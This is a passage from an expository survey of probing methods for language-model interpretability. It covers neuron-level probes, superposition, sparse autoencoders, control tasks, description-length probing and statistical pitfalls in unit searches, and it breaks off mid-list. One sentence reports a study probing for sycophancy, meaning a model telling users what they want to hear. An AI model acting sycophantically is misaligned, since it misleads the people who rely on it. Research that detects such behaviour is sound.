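Gurnee and colleagues found that some properties of whole passages have a neuron that tracks them closely, which they call a context neuron. One activates on tokens in French, and another on US patent documents. A third, in layer 6 of the 1-billion-parameter model, activates on the word "return" only if the surrounding code is in Go. Many programming languages use "return", so one plausible function of such a neuron is to signal to later layers which version of an ambiguous token is present.

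The researchers then ablated the neurons by setting their activations to zero for every token. The model's loss rose in the matching context and hardly changed elsewhere. Ablating one neuron raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% in the smallest model, but by only 0.2% in the largest.

That is a 40-fold drop, and the largest model has about 43 times as many neurons as the smallest. The similar ratios may be a coincidence, but a simple explanation is that a larger model spreads the same work over more neurons. The largest model might have several neurons for French, or it might get the same information from elsewhere. Either way, a neuron can predict a property very well even when the model barely depends on it.

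Even the clearest context neurons don't exactly match the categories people use to describe them. Many of the code neurons are inactive inside code comments, and the French neuron also responds to French names in text that isn't French. It's also very hard to rule out that a neuron responds to something else too rare to appear in a sample. Gurnee and colleagues say the context neurons seem monosemantic (responding to only one feature) but don't think current methods can prove it.

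Sparse probes also found neurons that tracked facts about people, such as their sex or whether they were alive. Ablating one of these neurons had very little effect on how well the model could classify people by gender, occupation and whether they were living. Perhaps an earlier layer had already computed the fact and the neuron was only responding to it, or other neurons held the same information.

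### "Social security" in three polysemantic neurons

Compound words gave different results. "Social" and "security" are separate tokens that together mean something neither means alone, so the model needs to detect the combination. For each of the 21 compound words, the dataset had 2,000 short snippets ending in the full phrase, 4,000 ending in its first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 ending in a different word followed by its second word.

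On this dataset, a single neuron was often enough to separate a phrase from its near-misses, and many neurons did so almost perfectly. But when the team tested the same neurons on a much wider range of text, they also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model activates for both "prime factors" and "International Coven" (presumably the start of "Covenant").

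Three neurons in the same early layer each activate more strongly for "social security" than for either word in another combination, but each also responds to other phrases, sometimes more strongly. The sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other observed combination of tokens. This works because the three neurons respond to different sets of other phrases, so only the target phrase activates all of them. None of the three reliably detects the phrase on its own in ordinary text, although a probe on the original dataset would have suggested otherwise.

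Gurnee and colleagues consider this the first example of superposition among neurons in a real language model. They argue first that a model has to recognise far more phrases than it has neurons. They then rely on evidence that the neuron axes are meaningful, because if they were not, a property spread over three neurons might only show that the axes were badly chosen.

Phrases are well suited to superposition because two different two-word phrases can't end at the same token. Suppose a readout for phrase A gives 1 when A is present and 0.5 when phrase B is present, because their directions overlap. A neuron can remove this interference by doubling the readout, subtracting 1 and replacing negative results with zero, which gives 1 for A and 0 for B. If both phrases could end at the same token, the readout would be 1.5 and the neuron would output 2 instead of 1.

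A property like "this text is French" is harder to store this way. The model may have to build it up from many small clues, with no sharp boundary between yes and no, so a little interference could look like weak evidence of French. The property also helps predict almost every token in the passage, so it may be worth giving it a dedicated neuron.

The weights offer some independent evidence. Suppose a model stores $n$ mutually exclusive features in two dimensions by placing them evenly around a circle of radius $\alpha$, then reads each one back with a ReLU and a bias $b$. For each feature to come back as exactly 1 when present and 0 when absent, we need

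$$\alpha^2\Big(1 - \cos\frac{2\pi}{n}\Big) = 1, \qquad b = -\alpha^2 \cos\frac{2\pi}{n}.$$

For five features, $\alpha$ is about 1.2 and $b$ is about −0.45; for 100 features, they are about 22.5 and −506. Packing in more features therefore takes larger weights and more negative biases. Gurnee and colleagues saw this pattern in roughly the first quarter of the layers in all seven models when they multiplied each neuron's bias by the size of its input weights.

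I think this is only suggestive. The construction has one output neuron for every feature, while an MLP layer is difficult because it has fewer neurons than features. Something else could also produce large weights and negative biases early in a network.

The number of neurons that a probe needs may also understate how many the model uses. In early layers of the 1-billion-parameter model, between one and five neurons usually stood out for each compound word, but the rest of the top 50 still had high F1 scores. A probe's logistic loss, which is lower when correct answers are more confident, kept improving as the researchers added neurons, until a break point after which more didn't help. They suggest that this point might better indicate how many neurons store the compound word. Later layers would benefit from a wide gap between the compound word and everything else, which near-perfect classification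 doesn't require.

### Larger models don't always use fewer neurons

On average, larger models needed fewer neurons for the same F1 score, but the trend varied widely across groups of properties. Programming languages and facts about people could be read from fewer neurons as models grew, while the number needed for parts of speech and compound words hardly changed. The smallest models seemed to have the sparsest encodings of some of the simplest features of the raw text.

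Gurnee and colleagues suggest that two processes have opposing effects on single-neuron probes as models grow. Larger models learn rarer features that smaller ones miss, and some of these get their own neurons. A fact about a person's career may get its own neuron in a model with 500,000 neurons but not in one with 12,000. A larger model can also split a broad feature into finer ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting in online posts. A single-neuron probe for capital letters would then do worse on the larger model, even though that model represents capital letters in more detail.

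A fall in accuracy at $k=1$ may mean only that the researcher's label has become too coarse for the model. All seven models come from one family and were trained on the same data, and the largest is small by current standards, so it is hard to know how general these trends are.

### Why three neurons can succeed where one fails

Splitting is one of several reasons a probe might do badly with one neuron and well with three. The three simple cases below are easy to confuse. In each, neurons are either on or off.

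- **Union.** The property is "athlete", and there is one neuron each for basketball, baseball and hockey players. One person in eight is an athlete, the three sports are equally common, and nobody plays two.
- **Composition.** The property is "living female soccer player", the example from the previous section, with one neuron for each of its three parts. Each neuron is on for half of the people in the dataset, independently of the others.
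- **Superposition.** The property is a rare phrase. Each of three neurons responds to it and to three unrelated phrases that are just as common, and no two neurons share any of those other phrases.

| | Neurons on when the property is present | Precision, $k=1$ | Recall, $k=1$ | F1, $k=1$ | F1, $k=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union | exactly one | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Composition | all three | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
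| Superposition | all three | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

All three cases give a perfect probe at $k=3$, so the jump in F1 can't distinguish them. Co-activation identifies the union, because only one neuron is on for any given athlete. It doesn't separate the other two cases, because in both, all three neurons are on whenever the property is present.

Distinguishing composition from superposition requires looking at what else activates each neuron. In composition, the "living" neuron has a meaning of its own, so the other people who activate it are all alive. In superposition, the other phrases that activate a neuron have nothing in common. A neuron that responds to knives, forks and spoons is presumably about cutlery, but there is no formal test for when several things share a meaning, so the distinction can be a matter of judgement.

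Precision and recall at $k=1$ give a first hint of what a neuron responds to. High precision with low recall suggests that it responds to something narrower than the label, as when the label is a union of several narrower features. Low precision with high recall suggests that it responds to something broader, or to several unrelated things. All the compound-word neurons had higher recall than precision, which fits superposition.

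In the largest Pythia model, searches for two grammatical properties found one neuron that was active on more than the target property and another that was active on only part of it. Neither matches a standard grammatical category. The search for passive verbs found a neuron active on all of them, but also on neighbouring prepositions and on participles that modify nouns. The search for verbs in general found a neuron active on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive ones.

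Gurnee and colleagues probed for types of athlete and found separate neurons for different sports. Most responded to anything about their sport, not just players' names. The exception was the hockey neuron, which seems to respond to text about Canada.

### Searching learned features instead of neurons

If neurons mix several features together, it may be better to unmix them first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to do this by converting the activation vector $x$ into a much longer vector

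$$f = g\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big),$$

in which nearly all entries are zero for any given input. Training encourages the few active entries to contain enough information to reconstruct $x$. Each entry is a learned feature, and a $k$-sparse probe can choose among these features as it would among neurons. If "social security" has its own feature, a search over SAE features should find it at $k=1$.

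In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features predict better than methods that use the original activations. They collected 113 yes-or-no datasets, on questions such as whether a headline was on the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. They used SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million features, chose the 16 or 128 features whose means differed most between the two classes, and trained a probe with an L1 penalty on those. They compared these probes with five standard methods on the original activations, including ordinary logistic regression (a dense probe).

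Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes to the available methods improved test results. For each dataset, they used validation data to choose the best method, then measured that method's performance on the test set. The validation step guards against making a new method look good by trying many versions and reporting the best. With plenty of balanced training data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance was slightly lower than when SAE probes were not an option.

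On average, SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement when data were scarce, imbalanced or mislabeled. The team tested training sets as small as two examples, classes making up as little as 5% of the data, and data with up to half of the labels flipped at random. SAE probes might have helped in these conditions because a small set of meaningful features should leave less room for overfitting.

Sparse probes did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, because the feature wasn't active on the French phrase at all. The search had found a very localised encoding of the English phrase rather than of the concept.

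One result favoured a very small probe. The team suspected that many labels were wrong in a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and a vote among three language models differed from 25% of the labels. On those sentences, a single SAE feature matched the vote more often than a 128-feature probe did, and both matched it far more often than logistic regression did. A probe with one input has little capacity to learn the errors in its training labels. Over all the sentences, however, the three methods did about equally well.

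Stronger baselines also reduced an apparent success of SAE probes. When both methods used the last token, SAE probes beat the baselines on only 2.2% of datasets. When the SAE probes instead took each feature's maximum over the whole text, they won on 19.6% of the 60 datasets in that test, partly because the baselines still used only the last token. Once the baselines could also combine information across tokens, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%.

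SAEs have improved since the first versions, but their results on these datasets have changed little. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found that newer ones did slightly better, though the trend wasn't statistically significant. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports that a newer design clearly beat the available alternatives on SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, but beat them only marginally on the same 113 datasets.

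### Neurons do surprisingly well in direct comparisons

Most of these results compare a few SAE features with a probe that can read the whole layer. They show that SAE features aren't the best choice when the only goal is accurate prediction, but not whether they are better than neurons for finding a small subset of units that carries the property.

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with learned features more directly on the 113 datasets, using transcoders. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single set of activations. To make the neurons comparable to these features, they kept only the strongest neuron activations in each layer and treated a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate units. Neurons matched or beat the learned features for all eight transcoders, which came from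 the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families.

One reason may be that many learned features are nearly the same as single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski call something a neuron feature if both its input and output weights closely match those of one neuron. In the late layers of Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, neuron features made up 6% to 37% of transcoder features but 58% to 83% of feature activations. A search over transcoder features will therefore often return something that a search over neurons could have found.

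The other learned features were also less reproducible. The researchers trained two copies of a transcoder with about 256,000 features, changing only the random seed. About 20,400 features in one copy had a close match in the other, and 12,600 of those were neuron features. A sparse probe may thus select a learned feature that wouldn't exist in a retrained transcoder. Retraining the transcoder doesn't change the neurons, since they are part of the model itself.

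Two-word phrases were the main exception. Transcoder features predicted them slightly better than neurons did, and the difference was much larger in the text that activated each selected unit most strongly. That text contained the right phrase in 75.6% of cases for transcoder features, but almost never for neurons. One would expect this if phrases are in superposition among neurons and the transcoder has partly separated them.

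Neurons in some newer models may be more specific. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model (one that activates only some of its MLP blocks for each token), the figure for neurons was 20.1%. These models have many more neurons in total, so more phrases may have their own neuron.

Neurons that predict a label accurately aren't necessarily easy to interpret. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, compared 100 random SAE features with 100 random MLP neurons. The features' activations were significantly easier to interpret on average, and the neurons typically responded to several unrelated contexts. This is compatible with the probing results, because a sparse probe uses the few neurons that best predict a label rather than a random sample, and those neurons can be useful even if they also respond to things that the dataset doesn't contain.

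The choice of units can also change whether a property looks localised. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) reports on probes for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in Gemma-2 models. A probe on SAE features put large weights on a handful of features and almost no weight on the rest. A probe on the residual stream was more accurate, but its weights were all small and none stood out. The residual-stream result is weak evidence of a distributed encoding, for the same reason as in BERT.

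### Which properties are localised

The properties most likely to be found in a single neuron are broad features of a passage, such as the human or programming language it is written in. These properties are common, they help predict many tokens, and the model has to infer them from context. Single neurons can also predict facts about people, more often in larger models.

Specific phrases are sparse in the sense that a few neurons predict them well, but those neurons also help detect many other phrases. Single concepts can also be represented this way. When Shabalin and Piotrowski gave Gemma 3 4B a prompt about translating the Russian word for "red", the model used three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 and had no dedicated neuron for red there. Transcoder features that combined two to four neurons did pick out the colour.

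A small group of neurons can represent a numerical property, with each neuron covering part of the range. In Gemma 3 4B, some neurons are most active at particular character positions within a line, which could help the model decide when to start a new one. Seven of eight clear line-position features in a transcoder each followed the activity of a single neuron. A yes-or-no probe for "near the end of the line" might need only one of these neurons, but predicting the exact position would take more.

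Grammatical properties differ in how many units they take. In BERT-era models, interjections and the word "to" took few units, and sentence structure took many. In Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons were enough for the narrow task of choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, although they selected the neurons by their estimated effect on the output, not with probes. That is a tiny part of the model but far more than the two or three neurons that can predict some other properties.

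False statements were one of two groups of properties in the Pythia study that didn't appear to be sparse, although dense probes did fairly well on both. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the probe was detecting the model's confusion at an unexpected ending rather than falsehood itself. Other researchers have since reported small sets of neurons that predict hallucinations, so the results may depend heavily on how researchers define and sample the errors.

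The other property was whether a token had a particular prefix or suffix. The likely explanation is that a token's spelling never changes, so its embedding can already contain this information before the first MLP layer, and no neuron needs to compute it. A search of the MLP neurons can therefore miss a simple property that the model stores elsewhere.

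## Probes that memorise and searches that succeed by luck

Nearly all the results in the previous section depend on a probe's accuracy, which can be high for reasons that have little to do with the model. A flexible probe can learn the labels by itself, and a search over thousands of units will find some that match the labels by chance.

### Random labels for every word

Suppose a probe predicts each word's part of speech from a layer's activations for that word. Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that identifies each word and memorises its label would do well even if the layer did not encode part of speech.

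In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how well a probe can memorise labels. They gave each distinct word one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and used that tag wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might be labelled a preposition in every sentence. A probe can predict these labels only by identifying the word and recalling its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

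They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, an older language model built from recurrent networks:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Adding a second hidden layer of 1,000 units made little difference (97.3% on the real tags and 93.2% on the random ones). Accuracy on the real tags was almost the same for every probe, but the large multilayer probes could have reached most of that accuracy by memorising. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 12 points on the random ones. Dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, didn't help, but training on fewer sentences did, presumably because the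 real tags follow rules that take fewer examples to learn than a list of random tags.

In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) ran the same check on RoBERTa, a transformer. Their multilayer probe scored 96% on real tags and 63% on random ones. They trained it on the random tags for only as many steps as on the real ones, which may have made it look more selective than it was.

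Belinkov points out that it is less clear how to build a control task for properties of whole sentences. Words recur across texts, so a probe can memorise a fixed random label for each word and reuse it, but passages usually don't recur. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) instead shuffles the labels among the texts. Memorising shuffled labels doesn't help on new texts, so even a huge probe should score at chance on them. Shuffling therefore gives a chance baseline and can expose test texts that also occur in the training set, but it doesn't measure a probe's capacity to memorise.

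### Control accuracy depends on the layer too

Hewitt and Liang designed the control task so that only the probe could learn it. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this in *Probing via Prompting* by running the task on GPT-2 and on a copy with randomly reset parameters. A linear probe's accuracy on random tags was 48.8% on GPT-2 and 35.8% on the copy, while a multilayer probe's was 69.6% on GPT-2 and 45.7% on the copy. If the probe alone were responsible, its accuracy should have been the same on both models.

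In Hewitt and Liang's results, by contrast, a linear probe got more of the random tags right on an untrained recurrent layer that received ELMo's trained word vectors (about 75.7%) than on ELMo's first layer (71.2%). In both studies, control accuracy seems to depend on how easily a probe can tell which word it is reading. The reset GPT-2 had lost its trained word vectors, but the untrained recurrent layer still had them and had mixed in little else.

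Selectivity depends on both the probe and the layer. It is most useful for choosing between probes on the same activations. Differences between layers are harder to interpret, though they can still suggest an explanation. ELMo's second layer gave 96.6% accuracy on the real tags, slightly below the first layer, but had a higher selectivity of 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's accuracy is slightly higher because word identity is easier to read from it, not because it encodes parts of speech better.

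### A layer holds no more information than its input

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue against preferring probes that are bad at memorising. They treat probing as a way to estimate the mutual information between a label $T$ and a whole representation $R$, $I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$. This is the same measure used earlier to rank single units. A probe's average loss on new data can't be lower than $H(T \mid R)$, the uncertainty left once $R$ is known. Each probe therefore gives a lower limit on the mutual information, and the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however large that probe is. They therefore see no difference between a probe learning the task and a representation encoding it.

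By the same reasoning, computing activations from the sentence $S$ can't add information about the label, so $I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$. If every sentence produces different activations, they in principle determine the sentence, and the two quantities are equal. BERT's activations then contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence does. Awkwardly, so would those of an untrained network that kept all sentences distinct. Representations still differ in how easily a probe can extract the information, and Pimentel and colleagues want future work to define this "ease of extraction" more rigorously.

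The argument is an even bigger problem for small subsets of units. If activations had unlimited precision, a single unit could take a different value for every text, and an unrestricted probe could use that value to look up any property. Every property would then count as localised in one unit. The distinction between localised and distributed encodings makes sense only for a restricted family of probes, such as linear ones. Almudévar and Ortega's usable information, described earlier, includes such a restriction.

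Pimentel and colleagues also propose an alternative to control tasks. A control function $c$ removes information from the representation, for instance by replacing BERT's contextual vector for a word with a fixed fastText vector. The gain, $I(T;R) - I(T;c(R))$, is how much more information the representation $R$ carries about the property $T$ than $c(R)$ does. In English, a part-of-speech tag has 3.61 bits of uncertainty. A probe on BERT left 0.23 bits and a probe on fastText left 0.39, so the gain was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original uncertainty.

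BERT did better than fastText in only five of eleven languages. In the other six, the estimated gain was slightly negative. The true gain can't be negative, because BERT's activations also identify the word. Even the best of the 50 deep probes trained for each estimate had failed to extract everything, so ease of extraction still affected the results. Belinkov reports that *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) found control functions and control tasks to be almost equivalent criteria, so the choice between them matters less than one would expect from the debate.

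### Measuring effort in bits

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) gives one way to measure ease of extraction. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. A probe that assigns probability $p$ to the correct label lets her send that label in $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 1 bit for $p = 0.5$ and 0.15 bits for $p = 0.9$. Bob also needs the probe, so its complexity adds to the length of the message.

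Their online code handles this without sending any weights. Alice sends the first block of labels with no probe at all. She and Bob then train identical probes on that block, use them to encode the next one, retrain on everything so far, and continue. With $K$ possible labels and $t_1$ texts in the first of $S$ blocks, the total is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(\text{labels in block } i+1),$$

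where $\theta_i$ are the weights after training on the first $i$ blocks.

This small example has 800 texts and two yes-or-no properties. The probe gives every correct label in a block the same probability, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

| Labels sent | Easy property: $p$ | Bits | Hard property: $p$ | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 0.50 | 100 | 0.50 | 100 |
| Next 100 | 0.90 | 15 | 0.55 | 86 |
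| Next 200 | 0.95 | 15 | 0.70 | 103 |
| Last 400 | 0.95 | 30 | 0.90 | 61 |
| Total | | 160 | | 350 |

Sending the labels without a probe would take 800 bits. After training on all 800 texts, the two probes might be equally accurate, but the hard property's labels take more than twice as many bits to send because its probe needed more examples to reach that accuracy.

Code length distinguished real tags from random ones when accuracy did not. On ELMo's context-free word vectors, Voita and Titov's multilayer probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the random tags took 302,000 bits to encode and the real ones 173,000. Across ten probe designs, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, but the code for the real tags was shorter in all ten.

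Voita and Titov also tried a variational code, which directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights and removes units the probe doesn't need. The probe kept between 33 and 75 units in each of its last two layers on real tags, and between 137 and 481 on random tags. The two codes gave closely matching results, though both depend on the type of probe and on the dataset. Description-length probes are still in use, for example in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025).

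### The best of 10,000 noise units

A search over units can mislead even if the probe is too simple to memorise anything. Suppose a layer has 10,000 units that contain only noise, and a researcher has 100 texts, half of them French. Each unit predicts "French" when its activation is above zero. Every prediction is a coin flip, so a unit gets 50 of the 100 right on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The best of 10,000 such units will be about 3.85 standard deviations above the average:

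$$50 + 3.85 \times 5 \approx 69.$$

The search returns a unit with 69% accuracy on the texts used for the search, but its expected accuracy on new texts is 50%. If the search also chooses the best threshold and direction for each unit, the selected unit's accuracy on the search texts is about 72%.

Combining lucky units makes this worse. A majority vote of the five best noise units would classify about 80% of the 100 texts correctly, and a vote of the best 21 would exceed 90%. Accuracy that rises with $k$ on the texts used for the search is therefore not evidence that a property is spread over several units.

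The problem shrinks quickly with more texts, as the expected score of the best single noise unit shows:

| Noise units searched | 100 texts | 1,000 texts | 10,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62% | 54% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 56% | 52% |
| 524,000 (all neurons in the largest Pythia model studied) | 73% | 57% | 52% |

Fitting a dense linear probe on 4,096 units to 100 texts means solving 100 equations with 4,096 unknown weights. Unless the texts' activation vectors are linearly dependent, an exact solution exists for any labels, including random ones, so perfect accuracy on the training texts is not evidence that the units encode the property.

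Researchers in other sciences learned this from data with similar proportions. Studies of gene activity often measure thousands of genes in a few dozen patients. *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection* notes that with so few samples, a classifier's error on its own training samples is usually zero. Cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data for testing, doesn't help if the researcher has already used all the data to choose the genes. *A scale space approach for unsupervised feature selection in mass spectra classification* cites an experiment in which this mistake produced perfect classification of fake data. Neuroscientists call the mistake circular analysis or "double dipping", which *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* defines as using the same data first to select what to analyse and then to test it.

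### What sparsity limits

Limiting a probe to five units greatly reduces its capacity to memorise. A linear probe that chooses among 45 tags has about 46,000 weights if it reads all 1,024 of ELMo's coordinates, but only 225 if it reads five units. The five-unit probe has little room to store a list of thousands of words, and a single threshold has even less.

Searching for the best five units gives a probe many more ways to fit labels by luck than fixing the units in advance. There are $2^{100}$ ways to label 100 texts as French or not. A linear probe on five fixed units can produce about $2^{27}$ of them. But a layer of 4,096 units has about $2^{53}$ subsets of size five, so the search can produce up to $2^{80}$ labellings. Choosing the units accounts for about two-thirds of this freedom, measured in bits. Since $2^{80}$ is still a tiny fraction of $2^{100}$, a perfect fit to random labels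 is unlikely, although a fairly good one is easy to find. With only 50 texts there are $2^{50}$ labellings, fewer than the number of subsets, so this count cannot rule out a perfect fit. With 1,000 texts, the search covers at most $2^{97}$ of $2^{1000}$ labellings, so luck is very unlikely to produce even a close fit.

Description length accounts for the freedom to choose a unit if Alice has to tell Bob which one to use. Naming one of 10,000 units takes 13.3 bits. With the lucky noise unit at 69% accuracy, sending 100 labels takes about 89 more bits. The total is roughly 103 bits, more than the 100 she would need without a probe, so using the unit does not compress the labels. A unit with 90% accuracy would bring the total down to about 60 bits.

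### A procedure for the search

The remedies are simple, but a researcher has to apply them to the whole search and not just to the final probe.

1. Divide the texts into three sets, keeping near-duplicates and texts from the same source or template together. For a word-level property, also keep each word in only one set.
2. Choose the units on the first set. This includes any filtering, the choice of layer and the value of $k$.
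3. Train a new probe on those units with the second set.
4. Measure its accuracy once, on the third set.
5. Shuffle the labels and repeat the entire search, many times.
6. Run the same probe on $k$ random units, and run the full search on an untrained copy of the model.

The second set matters because a probe trained on the texts that were used to select the units can't distinguish lucky units from informative ones. On fresh texts, a lucky unit no longer predicts the label, so the new probe can give it a weight near zero. The third set is needed for the same reason as with the accuracy curves earlier, which is that scoring a subset on data that helped choose it biases the score. *Very Important Pool (VIP) genes* describes this bias as milder than the bias from choosing genes on all the data.

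If there are few texts, splitting them into three sets may leave each set too small to be useful. The alternative is cross-validation with a new search in every round. The searches will often select different units, so the average accuracy describes the search method, not any one list of units. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* makes this point about lists of genes.

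### Shuffling before the search

The shuffling has to come before the search. Suppose the researcher first finds the noise unit with 69% accuracy and only then shuffles the labels to see how well that unit does by chance. The shuffled scores will be around 50%, and a score of 69% or more will occur about once in 11,000 shuffles, which looks like overwhelming evidence. If the researcher instead repeats the search after each shuffle, the winning units will also score about 69%, and the original result will look ordinary. With $B$ shuffles, an original score $T$ and shuffled scores $T_b$, the p-value is

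$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{1 + B}.$$

Twenty shuffles can give a p-value as low as 0.048, and 1,000 can give 0.001.

Some recent studies repeat the whole procedure each time they shuffle the labels. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) used 1,000 shuffles and, in one of its tests, chose the probe's penalty strength again for each. *Excess Separability* (2026) took the best score over all layers in every shuffle, which accounts for the choice of layer. With a linear regression probe, 1,000 shuffles take seconds on a laptop because most of the calculation doesn't involve the labels and only has to be done once, but logistic probes don't have this shortcut.

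If the third set is truly separate, an ordinary significance test on it is enough to rule out luck, and shuffling mainly checks for leaks between the sets.

*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) shows how much a search can exaggerate a real result. Robbani looked for attention heads in Mistral-7B whose activations arrange demographic groups in the way that real survey answers do, measured by RSA. For groups defined by age and political party, the best of 1,024 heads had a correlation of 0.74. When he chose the head on one part of the data and scored it on another, the correlation was 0.59 to 0.63. For race and religion, it fell from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32, and the chosen head changed almost at random from one split to the next. When the groups were shuffled, so that any match was luck, the 95th percentile of the best head's correlation was 0.34 to 0.46, depending on the type of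 group. Each head has 128 coordinates, so a search over single units would have far more candidates.

### Random units and untrained models

The comparison with random units also has to use new texts. On the texts used for the search, the five best noise units score about 80% and five random ones score about 50%, although neither group contains any information. On the third set of texts, both groups score 50%.

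A few random sets are enough for a rough comparison. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) compared each chosen set of neurons with five random sets of the same size, though it measured how well the neurons steered the model's output, not how well they predicted a label. It tested 72 labels, so about four would reach $p < 0.05$ by chance alone. Forty-three did, and 42 of those remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

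An untrained model is a stricter baseline for a probe than guessing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) trained linear probes for sentiment in film reviews on each layer of BERT and of 100 copies with random weights. The probes on every layer of the trained model clearly beat guessing, but none did significantly better than those on the random copies. For parts of speech, only the probes on the middle layers did significantly better. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis of the time found voxels that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it didn't correct for the number of voxels tested.

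The other layers may still contain the information, because words such as "awful" predict sentiment by themselves, and a random network can pass on enough of that signal for a probe to use. The comparison with a random network measures what training added. In Pythia-160m, a probe on the token embeddings explained about 45% of the variation in the locations of places. Random layers on top of these embeddings reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, whereas the trained layers did significantly better.

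Code length shows the effect of training more clearly than accuracy does. In Voita and Titov's experiments, a probe for parts of speech had 97.8% accuracy on ELMo's first layer and 95.7% on a version with random weights above the word vectors. The code was about 50% longer for the random version (294,000 bits compared with 192,000).

A sparse probe needs a separate search for the best five units in the untrained model, so that both searches have the same opportunity to find units that score well by chance. Testing the positions of the five units found in the trained model isn't enough, because those positions have no special role in the untrained one.

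## Probes that read a correlated property

A probe can pass every check in the previous section and still read the wrong property. Suppose 90% of the false statements in a dataset contain the word "not", compared with 10% of the true ones. A unit that responds to "not" then predicts falsehood with 90% accuracy, and it does just as well on held-out statements from the same dataset. Random or shuffled labels don't reveal the problem, because they detect memorisation and chance, whereas this accuracy comes from a real correlation between "not" and falsehood in the dataset.

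### What the negative examples rule out

The choice of negative examples largely determines which properties a probe can tell apart. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with a search for a unit that represents "politician". If the dataset contains only people's names, some of them politicians, a unit for politicians may score no better than one that responds to anything political, such as the phrase "The Democratic Party". If the negatives are random tokens instead, a unit for people in general scores almost as well, because few random tokens refer to people. To rule out both alternatives, the negatives must include both names of people outside politics and political text that doesn't name a politician.

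Even a dataset with the right negatives may have too few of them. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron with an F1 score above 0.95 for the titles of academic papers, but fewer than half of its activations were on paper titles. The rest were on section titles, which are so rare among non-title tokens that they hardly affected the score.

For example, suppose a corpus of a million tokens has 1,000 tokens in paper titles and 1,500 in section titles, and a neuron is active on both kinds and no others.

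| Tokens used for scoring | Paper titles | Section titles | Other | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper titles and 9,000 random negatives | 1,000 | 14 | 8,986 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| The whole corpus | 1,000 | 1,500 | 997,500 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Paper titles and section titles only | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Recall is 1 in every row. The first row looks excellent because a random sample of 9,000 negatives contains only about 14 section-title tokens. In the last row the neuron is on for every token, so it can't distinguish the two kinds of title. AUC would still be 0.999 on the whole corpus, hiding the problem, because section titles make up only 0.15% of the negatives. A researcher can avoid this by listing what activates the neuron in ordinary text and adding those cases to the dataset as negatives.

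### A probe may use a second property that it doesn't need

One might expect a probe to ignore a correlated property when the intended one already separates the classes perfectly. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this isn't always so. Their result has four premises:

1. The activations split cleanly into coordinates $z_p$, which change when the intended property changes, and coordinates $z_m$, which don't.
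2. A linear probe on $z_p$ alone can classify every training text correctly.
3. Consider the best such probe and the training texts closest to its boundary, known as the margin points. On these texts, $z_m$ also predicts the label.
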